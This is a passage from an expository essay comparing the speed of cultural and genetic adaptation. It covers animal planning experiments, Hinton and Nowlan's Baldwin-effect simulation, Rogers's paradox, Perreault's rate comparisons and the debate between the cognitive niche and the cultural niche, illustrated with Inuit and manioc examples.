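It is harder to show that the rat then judges the routes and picks the better one. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* (2017) describes a computer model that produces new routes across familiar ground without stored ones, using a memory of the goal and the way its simulated cells excite one another. A brain that worked this way could propose a good path without comparing it with any other. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), the sequences reached further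 ahead as rats gained experience, whether or not the rat went on to choose correctly. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) found that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when the hippocampus isn't working. Rats very probably hold a model of their surroundings and predict paths through it, but it remains uncertain whether they compare those paths before moving.

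Birds in the crow family have done well in behavioural tests of planning. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone tool and then took the box away. Later they offered the birds a tray holding the tool and several useless objects. The ravens took the tool about four times in five, although the box did not come back for another 15 minutes. They also chose tokens they could later exchange for food, and still planned successfully with a delay of 17 hours.

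Critics replied that the ravens need not have been thinking about the future. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017), in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?*, pointed out that the tool had brought the birds food many times during training, while the other objects had not. A model-free learner would therefore give the tool a high score and pick it whether or not it expected the box to return. Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, simulated learners of roughly this kind, with no representation of the future, and the simulations matched the ravens' results fairly well.

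A better test offers several objects that have all been useful before, only one of which suits the task ahead. Boeckle and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use*, ran such a test on another member of the crow family. They showed each crow a baited device, offered it five objects five minutes later, and let it reach the device ten minutes after that. The crows picked the right tool for the device they had seen and passed over tools that had worked on other occasions. This choice is much harder to explain by a simple score for each object.

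But the same species failed a different kind of test. Someone who sees the wind shake fruit from a branch could wait for more wind, or realise that they can shake the branch themselves. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2014) that set up a comparable situation with a puzzle box. Two-year-old children worked out the new action from what they had observed. The crows did not, though they readily repeated actions that had already brought them food. An animal can apparently choose well among familiar tools without being able to invent an action that reproduces an effect it has only observed.

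Apes have trouble with a simple test of whether they can prepare for more than one future. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016), in *Children's and Apes' Preparatory Responses to Two Mutually Exclusive Possibilities*, dropped a reward into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The reward could come out of either of two openings, so the sure way to catch it was to put a hand under each. They tested ninety children and eight apes (chimpanzees and orangutans). Most four-year-olds covered both openings on their first try. None of the two-year-olds or apes did. A few apes covered both in later trials, but this looked like trial-and-error learning.

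The apes may have failed for reasons unrelated to imagination. Perhaps missing half the rewards did not bother them, or the tube confused them. Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees Prepare for Alternative Possible Outcomes*, tested chimpanzees in a situation that probably made more sense to them, in which a human competitor tried to steal their food. When the chimpanzees could not tell which of two pieces the thief would go for, they protected both more often than when they knew the target. This weakens the claim that apes can consider only one future at a time, although a chimpanzee might protect both pieces because it feels less sure of each.

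More recent work has found other parts of internal simulation in apes. Schleihauf and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one container and then conflicting evidence that it was in another. The animals tended to change their choice when the new evidence was stronger and to stick with it when it was weaker. Further experiments suggested that they were weighing the evidence rather than following the latest clue. This matters because, as the 100 options showed, a model is of little use unless its owner can correct it.

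Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for Representation of Pretend Objects by Kanzi*, tested whether Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols, could keep track of pretend objects. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked him where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. He usually preferred real juice when he could have it, so he was not simply mistaking pretence for reality. Kanzi was only one animal, with a very unusual upbringing, and following someone else's pretence is not the same as imagining one's own actions in order to choose between them. Still, it is now hard to maintain that all kinds of imagination are exclusively human. Humans seem to differ more in how far ahead they can simulate, how many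 alternatives they consider, and how readily they invent new actions, though whether this difference explains human success is a separate question.

### When planning is worth the trouble

*Spatial Planning with Long Visual Range Benefits Escape from Visual Predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) uses computer simulations to explain why more animals don't rely on foresight if it is so useful. A simulated prey animal had to reach a safe place while a predator hunted it. In some runs it acted from habit, and in others it planned by simulating possible moves and the predator's responses. The runs also differed in how far the animals could see and how obstacles filled the space.

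Planning helped most in a patchy landscape like a savanna, where the prey could see the predator from a distance and use clumps of cover to get out of its sight. Planning gave little advantage when the animals could see only a short way, as in water, because by the time the prey saw the predator it had few choices left. It also helped little on open ground, where the prey could see far but had nowhere to hide, and among dense obstacles, where neither animal could see much.

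Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move from water to land, which greatly extended how far animals could see, made planning useful enough to evolve. Their simulations cannot show that it happened this way, and they cover only one kind of problem, using sight to escape a predator. Still, the result helps explain the animal evidence. Internal simulation is useful only when an animal has enough warning and can choose between actions that lead to different results. Otherwise, a quick habit works just as well and takes less effort.

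### How learning can speed up evolution

Natural selection and learning can also work together. In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can influence the direction of evolution without offspring inheriting what their parents learned. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection then favours descendants who learn it more easily, until part of the behaviour may become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

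*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with a very simple simulation. Each of 1,000 organisms had 20 genes, and each gene set one connection in its brain. An organism gained an advantage only if all 20 connections were right. Each connection had two possible settings, so there were 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If genes fixed every connection, a population of 1,000 would need about 1,000 generations of random guessing to produce one organism with the right combination. Its offspring would probably lose that combination straight away, because half their genes would come from an ordinary partner.

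Hinton and Nowlan therefore added a third version of each gene, which left the connection open for the organism to set by learning. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open. During its life, each organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, stopping if it found the winning combination. The sooner it found it, the more offspring it could expect, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never succeeded.

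An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed. The chance of having none was 0.75²⁰, so only about three of the first 1,000 organisms could succeed at all. An organism with ten right genes and ten open ones had 1,024 possible combinations to try, and 1,000 guesses gave it a 62% chance of finding the right one. If one more gene were right instead of open, there would be only 512 combinations, and the organism would usually succeed sooner and leave more offspring. Selection could now favor organisms that were nearly right, which it could not do before. Within 50 generations, the wrong versions of the genes had almost disappeared.

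The organisms did not inherit what their parents had learned, so each started with its open connections unset. Learning helped because it let one organism test many combinations, where its genes alone would have tested only one. The search was as blind as before, but a thousand organisms making 1,000 guesses each can make a million tests in a generation instead of a thousand.

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that suits their argument unusually well. A design is useless until every connection is right, and an organism can recognise success as soon as it occurs. When a partly right design is already partly useful, selection can improve it without help from learning, and learning may even slow evolution by hiding the differences between good and bad genes. If every animal in a group can easily learn to crack a nut, being born with the skill brings little advantage. Similarly, many connections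 in the simulation stayed open because learning them had become so quick. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin Expediting Effect*, concluded that the ability to adjust within a lifetime speeds up evolution only under fairly restrictive conditions.

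## Culture, and how much faster it changes than genes

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, organisms didn't inherit what their parents had learned, so each had to guess from scratch. A human child, however, can learn in an afternoon what took someone else years to find out. Biologists therefore describe culture as a second system of inheritance, which works alongside genes but passes on information by different routes.

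Genes pass only from parents to children, once, at conception. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, notes that cultural information can also pass from older people to unrelated younger ones, and between people of the same age. A potter who learned from her mother at ten might learn a new way to fire pots from a neighbour at forty and use it the same week. A good technique can therefore spread through a region within a single generation.

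People also pass on the changes they make, and unlike mutations, these changes can be meant to solve a problem. A potter who notices that pots with thin walls crack will make the walls thicker, and her pupils will start with thicker walls. Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, gives this as one reason to expect culture to change faster than genes.

Learners can often choose whom to copy, whereas nobody can choose the parents whose genes they inherit. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich imagine someone who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has its sinew plaited differently. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plaiting makes a difference. As long as good plaiting tends to go with good shooting, bows will improve even if nobody knows why. He could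 also copy the shape from the best bow-maker in his village and the plaiting from the best hunter in the next one, and end up with a better bow than either of them has. The tendency to copy successful people can also misfire, as when people buy T-shirts because a basketball star advertises them.

Culture does not always change quickly. Groups often punish people who break with custom, and many people prefer to do what everyone around them does. Perreault points out that Japanese smiths have made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the beaks of Darwin's finches change from year to year.

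### Rogers's paradox

In *Does biology constrain culture* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to show that copying doesn't necessarily help a population, even though it lets everyone benefit from a discovery that only one person had to work for. Few people expected this result, which came out of a dispute about how far natural selection keeps culture biologically useful.

Alex Mesoudi's *The evolution of social learning* explains why copying looks attractive using a hypothetical population that lives on wild mushrooms. One kind of mushroom is the best to eat, but now and then the environment changes and a different kind becomes best. Individual learners test the mushrooms themselves. They always find the right kind, but testing takes time and gives them stomach aches. Copiers avoid both by eating whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation ate, but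 their information may be out of date.

*Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of teaching notes, gives the payoffs as formulas. If copying is free, they come to:

Individual learner's fitness = 1 + b(1 − c)

Copier's fitness = 1 + bq, where q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

Here b is the benefit of the right behaviour, c is the share of that benefit that learning uses up, u is the chance that the environment changes in a given generation, p is the proportion of copiers in the population, and q is the chance that a copier has the right behaviour. A copier copies an individual learner, who was certainly right, with probability 1 − p, and another copier, who was right with probability q, with probability p. Either way, the behaviour still works only if the environment has not changed since, so q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq], which rearranges to the formula above.

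Let b be 1, c be 0.4 and u be 0.1, so that the environment changes about once in ten generations. An individual learner's fitness is always 1.6. The first copier to appear has a fitness of 1.9, because everyone she might copy is an individual learner and she avoids the loss of fitness from learning. Copiers therefore leave more offspring and become more common. But the more common they are, the more often they copy one another, and the older their information gets. If everyone copied, the whole population would be eating the wrong mushrooms after the first change, because nobody would be learning individually which ones were right.

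Copiers stop spreading when their fitness has fallen to 1.6, which happens when they make up five-sixths of the population. At that point everyone does exactly as well, on average, as if copying had never evolved. Easier learning or a more stable environment would change the proportion of copiers, but as long as both types persist, average fitness stays at the individual learners' level. Biologists call this Rogers's paradox. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes the copiers as "information scroungers" because they use what others have found out and add nothing to it.

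### How culture can help after all

Humans live in far more places than they could without culture, so Rogers's model must leave out something important. In the model, copying only saves the copier the effort of learning. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explained in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that culture raises average fitness once copying also makes people's own learning easier or more accurate.

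One way is by letting people choose when to learn for themselves. Boyd and colleagues mention Charles Goodyear, who spilled rubber on a hot stove, and Alexander Fleming, who noticed mould in his petri dishes. Both men had a rare chance to learn something valuable with little effort. An animal that can't learn from others has to rely on whatever evidence it finds, however poor, but a person can copy others most of the time and use her own judgement only when the evidence is unusually good.

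Another way is to let improvements accumulate. Designing a good bow from scratch is very hard, but improving a fairly good one is much easier, because about half of all small random changes to an imperfect design will improve it slightly. If everyone learned alone, a bow maker's improvements would be lost when she died, and her children would have to start again. If they can copy her finished bow, they start where she left off and can work on the next improvement.

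Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a simpler fix. A critical learner copies first, and learns for herself only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. With the numbers above, a population of critical learners would all have the right behaviour by the end of each generation. Nine times in ten, the next generation could copy it without losing fitness, and otherwise they would lose the usual amount to learning. Their average fitness would be 1.96, compared with 1.6 in Rogers's population.

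This calculation assumes that critical learners can always tell, without effort or risk, when a copied behaviour is bad. That is reasonable for poisonous mushrooms, but not for a bow that is slightly too thick or a medicine that does nothing. Boyd and colleagues similarly criticise a related model for assuming that people drop harmful habits through a free and error-free form of individual learning.

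Average fitness can also rise without any change in how people learn. If people mostly copy their relatives, individual learners help their own kin, so selection favours more individual learning than in Rogers's model. If the wrong behaviour is often fatal, selection removes people who have it, so the survivors are better models to copy. Boyd and colleagues say that a simulation by Franz and Nunn (2009) confirmed this effect.

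### Slow, intermediate and fast change

Rogers's formulas also show when copying is worthwhile at all. Setting the two fitnesses equal gives the proportion of copiers at which they stop spreading:

p = (c − u) / [c(1 − u)]

If learning for oneself uses up 40% of the benefit, copiers make up about 98% of the population when the environment has a 1% chance of changing each generation, 83% when the chance is 10%, and 36% when it is 30%. Copiers disappear when the chance of change is 40% or more, because what the previous generation knew is then wrong so often that everyone does better by learning for themselves.

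The model leaves out inborn behaviour, which works best when the environment hardly changes. Given thousands of generations, selection can build the right behaviour into the genes, so nobody has to spend time and effort learning it or risk copying the wrong person. The standard prediction is therefore that genes do best in slowly changing environments, social learning at intermediate rates of change, and individual learning when change is fast. Genes spread too slowly to follow an environment that changes every ten generations, but a child who copies adults there will usually be right. If the environment changes several times within a lifetime, what adults do is often out of date.

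One person can use all of these methods for different problems. A newborn knows how to suck without being shown. Later she learns from her family which plants are edible, but she has to check for herself which bushes still have berries on a given morning.

Genes can equip an animal to build complex structures when the problem it faces stays the same. The village weaver, an African bird, makes its nest by knotting grass stems onto a forked branch, weaving them into a ring, and then adding an egg chamber and an entrance. Boyd and colleagues report that the birds improve with practice but that social learning plays no part. Even a single-celled amoeba, *Difflugia corona*, builds a tiny house from grains of sand. Boyd and colleagues argue that, until recently, human tools were not obviously more complex than structures like these. Human tools differ in how quickly people can adapt them to a new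 place. For example, the best simple bows are long and made of dense, springy wood, which is not available in the high Arctic. The Inuit make short bows and lash a web of sinew to the back so that the wood doesn't break.

Genes and culture also affect each other. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood's theory that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. Once people have warm coats, there is less selection for thick fur. But culture can also create new selection pressures, as dairying did by making the ability to digest milk useful to adults.

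### Culture in other animals

Social learning is common among animals. Young rats, for example, come to prefer a food after smelling it on the fur of other rats, but any rat could have discovered that food by itself. Boyd and Richerson (1996) thought that, with a few exceptions, social learning in other species only spreads behaviours that individuals could have learned alone. On that view, only humans had cumulative culture.

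Two experiments published in 2024 weakened this view. In *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone*, Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bees a puzzle box containing sugar water. To open it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red one. Bees without a teacher never opened the box, even with up to 24 days to try. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. When untrained bees watched and worked alongside these demonstrators, about a third learned both steps without the extra reward.

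Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found something similar in *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*. At a sanctuary in Zambia, they gave chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next three months.

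These results show that bees and chimpanzees can learn skills they apparently could not have invented in the time available, but not that either species develops such skills on its own. Humans designed both tasks and trained the first performers. In the wild, members of the group would have to discover the skill themselves, probably in several small steps that others kept and improved. *The origins of human cumulative culture* acknowledges that chimpanzees have traditions and even some teaching, but says that nobody has yet found evidence of this kind of accumulation in chimpanzees beyond tools with three parts.

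In *Human Culture Is Uniquely Open-Ended Rather than Uniquely Cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman accept that other animals can accumulate culture but argue that the process soon stops, whereas human culture can apparently keep going. They attribute this to people's ability to put together long sequences of steps and reuse parts of one sequence in another. Someone who can make cord, for instance, can use it in a bowstring, a fishing net or a tent. Their claim fits the evidence better than the older claim that only humans accumulate culture, but it is hard to prove, because a culture that hasn't reached a limit yet may still have one.

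### Units for comparing tools with bodies

To find out how much faster culture changes, researchers need a unit that works for both arrowheads and jawbones. Biologists often use the darwin, named after Charles Darwin:

rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of something at the start and end of a period, and Δt is the period's length in millions of years. If the average length of arrowheads in a region increases from 30 mm to 33 mm in a century, the logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.095, and dividing it by 0.0001 million years gives about 950 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, a 10% increase counts the same in a mouse as in a whale.

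The haldane, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, measures change in standard deviations per generation instead. The rule-of-thumb limit for populations tracking a changing environment is therefore about 0.1 haldanes. Perreault preferred the darwin for tools because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations, and because the length of a generation is unclear for objects such as pots.

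Rates in either unit tend to look higher when measured over shorter periods. Suppose arrowheads become 5% wider over 50 years and return to their original width over the next 50. Someone who measured either half would find a rate of nearly 1,000 darwins, while someone who compared only the beginning and end of the century would find no change. Even without reversals, many traits change for a while and then stabilize. A beak can't keep growing for a million years and still work, so its average rate of change is lower over longer periods.

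Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than old ones, so they measure recent change over shorter periods, which makes it look faster. Perreault concluded that this effect explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record.

### Arrowheads against jawbones

In his 2012 study, Perreault compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts, most from North America, with 503 rates for animal bodies. The artefacts included stone points, pottery, clay pipes, longhouses and blocks of printer's type. For each he used a simple measurement, such as the width of a point or the depth of a pit house. He left out animals in laboratories and in places that people had disturbed, where evolution might be unusually fast.

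The artefacts changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, but these averages mix rates over a few months with rates over millions of years. When Perreault compared periods of equal length, the gap was wider over longer periods. Over about a month, artefacts and bodies both typically changed by about 1%. Over a year, artefacts changed by about 2.2% and bodies by 1.5%. Over 1,000 years, artefacts changed by 42% and bodies by 6%, so the cultural rate in darwins was nearly six times as high.

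Six is far below Vinge's "thousands", but it compares rates in calendar time. Most of the animals that changed measurably within a few months or years were short-lived, and they breed much faster than humans. Perreault therefore also calculated the change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years and leaving out fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. Boyd and colleagues took the result to show that culture changes about 50 times faster than bodies. But that figure applies to a period of a million years, much longer than any of the artefacts cover. The same published coefficients give about 42 times over 1,000 years and 35 times over one year.

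In Perreault's interpretation, culture lets humans adapt as quickly as short-lived animals while keeping the advantages of a long life. This describes the human advantage better than a single figure for how many times faster culture changes than genes. A mouse population can also change a lot in 20 years, but only through dozens of generations of births and deaths.

An important limitation of the study is that it measures change, whether or not the change is an improvement. A wider arrowhead may work better, or its makers may simply have followed a fashion. Some changes in animals can likewise result from chance or better food rather than selection. Perreault tried to deal with this by comparing large and varied samples. That is a sensible way to find a typical pace of change, but it can't show how fast either culture or genes solve problems.

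Boyd and colleagues describe cases where the improvement is easier to see, though it was slower than one might expect. The axes that European traders brought to North America in the 17th century had a light, rounded back. Over the next century, American blacksmiths gradually made the back heavier and flatter, so the axe swung more accurately and could also serve as a hammer. In Europe, the modern ship's rudder and the changes in ship design that went with it took more than 500 years to develop.

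### Songs, cars and moths

A study of more recent culture seemed to contradict Perreault. *The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020), by Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues, compared four kinds of cultural item with a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches and the peppered moths of northern England. The cultural items were American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, novels from 1840 to 1890, articles in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008, and cars sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. The cultural items changed at about the same speed as most of the animals, according to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020).

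Songs and cars vary a lot from year to year, but the researchers found that they tend to return to an average that moves only slowly. Leroi suggested that people like things to be moderately new, which would discourage large jumps. He admitted that the team had no data on computers or mobile phones, which he expected to change much faster than animals do.

Perreault replied that the team had chosen the wrong comparison, because its animals had generations of about a year. He thought the team should have asked how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as humans. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural items changed faster than human biology. But he thought short-lived animals were a fair comparison, because a song can influence other songs within about a year, so songs have a similar generation time.

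Both can be right, since they address different questions. If a generation of hit songs lasts about a year, the songs change about as much per generation as moths do. On Leroi's evidence, these parts of culture may get most of their speed from short generations rather than from larger or better-directed changes at each step. That is still a very large advantage for a species that takes more than 20 years to produce a new generation of adults.

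### Spreading over the planet

Perreault later tried to measure something closer to adaptation itself, based on how much of the world a group of animals can live in. *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (Perreault, 2026) put the human advantage at more than a hundredfold.

Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026) describes how a researcher estimated the amount of evolution a typical group of mammals would need to cover as much land as humans do, about 51 million square miles. He began with range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and combined the species into larger groups, such as families and orders. He then worked out how the size of a group's range relates to its age, number of species and variation in body size, and based his estimate on these relationships. Older and more varied groups tend to cover more land.

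The answer was about 88 million years, and Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports that it took some 2,200 separate species. Humans did it as one species in about 300,000 years. Dividing 88 million by 300,000 gives 293, which is rounded to 300.

That ratio depends heavily on the starting date. It would be almost 1,500 if measured from about 60,000 years ago, when humans began their main expansion out of Africa. But earlier members of the human genus had already carried stone tools into Asia, and including their culture by starting two million years ago lowers the ratio to 44.

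The comparison with a typical group of mammals also makes the human range look more exceptional than it is. Grey wolves are a single species and cover about half as much land as humans do, so an adaptable mammal can evidently spread very widely without splitting into hundreds of species. The estimate of 88 million years also has to come from the far end of the trend, where there are few groups to compare, because humans occupy as much land as all other mammals combined.

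Perreault's most distinctive evidence is that human groups specialise within that range, whereas wolves live in much the same way across large areas. The Kalahari hunter-gatherers of southern Africa might not survive long in Greenland, nor the Inuit in the Kalahari. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* found that the range of a mammal species is on average nearly 250 times as large as that of a human group with its own language. People can become local specialists, as animals do when they form new species, but they can still interbreed and learn from neighbouring groups.

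Mesoudi, who was not involved in the 2026 study, agreed that culture was probably a key to human success, but noted that cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these could also explain it. Perreault measured how much faster humans spread than other mammals typically do, and this method cannot separate the effect of culture from the effects of other unusual human traits.

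### Counting brain updates

The largest estimate comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who was arguing that human evolution is a poor guide to AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope assumes that a brain changes what it has learned at least twice a second. A 20-year generation lasts about 630 million seconds, so each person makes about 1.2 billion of these updates. In that time, natural selection makes one adjustment to the population's genes. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, that leaves about 120,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

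Pope guessed the fraction that culture keeps, and the answer depends directly on it. If culture keeps one part in ten million instead, its advantage falls to a factor of about 120. The calculation also treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks an update is probably worth more, because brains learn more efficiently than evolution does. But most of a person's updates concern things like where she left her shoes, while a generation of selection can draw on the lives and deaths of thousands of animals. Many people also learn the same things, so a million people do not add a million times as much knowledge as one person.

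The estimate is more useful for explaining why culture matters so much. By the same reckoning, an elephant's brain also makes well over a billion updates in its lifetime, but nearly all of what it learns is lost when it dies. In this account, humans pulled ahead of other animals by passing on more of what they learned, and did not need to learn much faster.

The published figures range from no advantage at all to a factor of 100,000, mainly because they count different things.

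| Source | Culture's speed relative to genes | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | "thousands of times" | Solving a problem by imagining actions, against solving it by natural selection |
| Perreault (2012) | 1.5 times over a year, nearly 6 times over 1,000 years | Change in the size of artefacts and of animal bodies, in calendar time |
| Boyd and colleagues, from Perreault's data | About 50 times | The same changes, per generation |
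| Lambert and colleagues | About the same | Modern songs, novels, articles and cars, against mostly short-lived animals |
| Perreault (2026) | About 300 times | Time taken to occupy the present human range |
| Pope | About 100,000 times | Brain updates that culture keeps, against one step of selection per generation |

Vinge was describing how quickly a person can solve a problem. His figure could be right even if the solution then takes centuries to spread, which would make the measured rates much lower. Pope counts steps of learning, not their results, so his figure could be right even if most steps changed nothing an archaeologist could dig up. The measured rates record visible change, but not how much it helped anyone. For example, hunters who replaced the spear-thrower with the bow had a new kind of weapon, but a study of their stone points would mainly show that the points had become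 smaller.

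## Whether foresight or culture made humans fast

Researchers disagree about whether humans got ahead of other animals more by reasoning about cause and effect or by copying practices that none of them fully understood. The bow, for example, required someone to think of it and many others to learn how to make it.

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the reasoning account in 1987 and called it the "cognitive niche". A niche is the role a species plays in its ecosystem. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, notes that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another living thing that has evolved defences against being eaten. Prey animals run or hide, and plants make poisons. Predators usually overcome such defences by evolving better weapons, and the prey then evolve better defences. Humans can use what Pinker calls "mental models of the world"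 to think up a trap or a way to remove a poison within a single lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving.

Pinker gives an example from the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who hunt armadillos by smoking them out of long burrows and listening at the ground for movement. After the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, one of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first try.

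This is very close to Vinge's argument. If it is right, internal simulation is the main reason humans adapt fast, and a better simulator should adapt faster still. But Pinker also credits language and cooperation, which he thinks evolved together with know-how because each of the three makes the other two more valuable.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes, but they argue that this is not enough to explain how one species came to live almost everywhere. They give most of the credit to cumulative culture. If they are right, internal simulation is just one source of new ideas, and faster simulation would help only if it produced improvements that other people kept.

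If reasoning produced a tool, someone once knew why it worked and could have explained it to others, but if copying and selection produced it, perhaps no one ever knew.

### Stranded in the Arctic

On King William Island in Arctic Canada, the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. Boyd and colleagues list some of what the Central Inuit had to know to live there. They made their best winter clothes from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore five layers on their feet. Women sewed boots with a complicated double stitch to keep them waterproof, using needles so fine that the holes they made were narrower than the thread. A seal hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and feel the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler. Then he hung a bit of down over the opening and waited, sometimes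 for hours, for it to move. A clever newcomer might work out any one of these techniques, but he would need most of them before his first winter.

In 1846 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, was looking for the Northwest Passage when ice trapped his ships near King William Island. His expedition had a large library and three years' food, but all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd writes in *Culture* that the Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew went on to complete the passage.

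The comparison is striking but imperfect. The Inuit there lived in small groups and Amundsen's party had only seven men, while Franklin's expedition had 129. Even skilled hunters might have gone hungry if that many had to live off one stretch of coast. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's crew.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because they were already used to living in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered with the group in 1853 and 1861 reported that it had no kayaks, no bows and none of the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Its snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. The group could not hunt caribou and could hunt seals for only part of the year.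 They remembered the missing tools but did not know how to make them.

In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. They had evidently needed the tools all along, but in forty years they had not managed to reinvent them with ordinary human intelligence. Part of the reason may be that the group was small and had few people to experiment. That explanation fits the cultural account, in which knowledge depends on how many people hold it and add to it.

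### Recipes nobody can explain

Pinker counts making poisonous plants edible among the achievements of reasoning. Manioc, also called cassava, is a hard case for this view because its bitter varieties release cyanide and take many steps to prepare. Joseph Henrich, one of the three proposers of the cultural niche, reports in *The Secret of Our Success* that to make the roots safe to eat, Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash them, boil the liquid separately, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it.

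Simply boiling the roots removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough cyanide to do harm over many years. A woman who reasoned from what she could taste and feel would therefore conclude that most of the work was pointless. She might correctly predict that the shortcut would produce a good meal. But thinking harder or faster would not protect her, because she would not know that the roots could poison her slowly.

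Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa in the 17th century without the Amazonian method for removing its cyanide. Some African communities developed effective methods of their own, but these spread slowly, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

The manioc case shows that people can benefit from a recipe they don't understand, but it doesn't show how the recipe began. Somebody may have started grating and soaking the roots to make them less bitter, and removed more poison than she knew.

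Boyd and colleagues report a similar pattern in Fiji, where several sea animals that people normally eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy. Taboos against pregnant and breastfeeding women eating these animals reduce fish poisoning. The women all know the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. They seem to learn the taboos from women with high standing, who give hardly any explanation.

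Children appear to be well suited to learning in this way. In experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that are necessary and some that plainly are not. Children copy all of them, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and so get the reward more efficiently. But a child who skipped the steps that seem useless when preparing manioc would slowly poison herself. People who copy what they don't understand will also keep useless or harmful customs, as long as the harm is not obvious.

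### Inventing, choosing and repairing

People who stress reasoning can reply that copying never produces the first example of anything. Somebody also has to decide what is worth copying, as Amundsen did, and work out why a copied tool has broken.

Boyd and colleagues use the following case to show how innovations spread, but it also supports this reply. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could throw a harpoon from a moving kayak, but when they got guns they found that the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried and failed to steady his kayak by trailing a line behind it. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, partly under water, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to break.

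Younger hunters copied him but made worse plates, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates worked, and the hunters could now shoot from their kayaks. Over the next 50 years, further small changes produced the modern kayak keel.

Reimer made a lot of progress by reasoning. He identified the problem, guessed that something at the stern would help, and borrowed a part from a very different kind of boat. Random changes to a kayak would have taken far longer to reach that point. But he did not foresee the version that worked. The men who made it did not foresee it either, and only had to notice that it was better.

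### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply had more powerful brains, they should outdo apes at every kind of problem. Under the cultural intelligence hypothesis, children instead start with special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and use them to acquire most of their other abilities.

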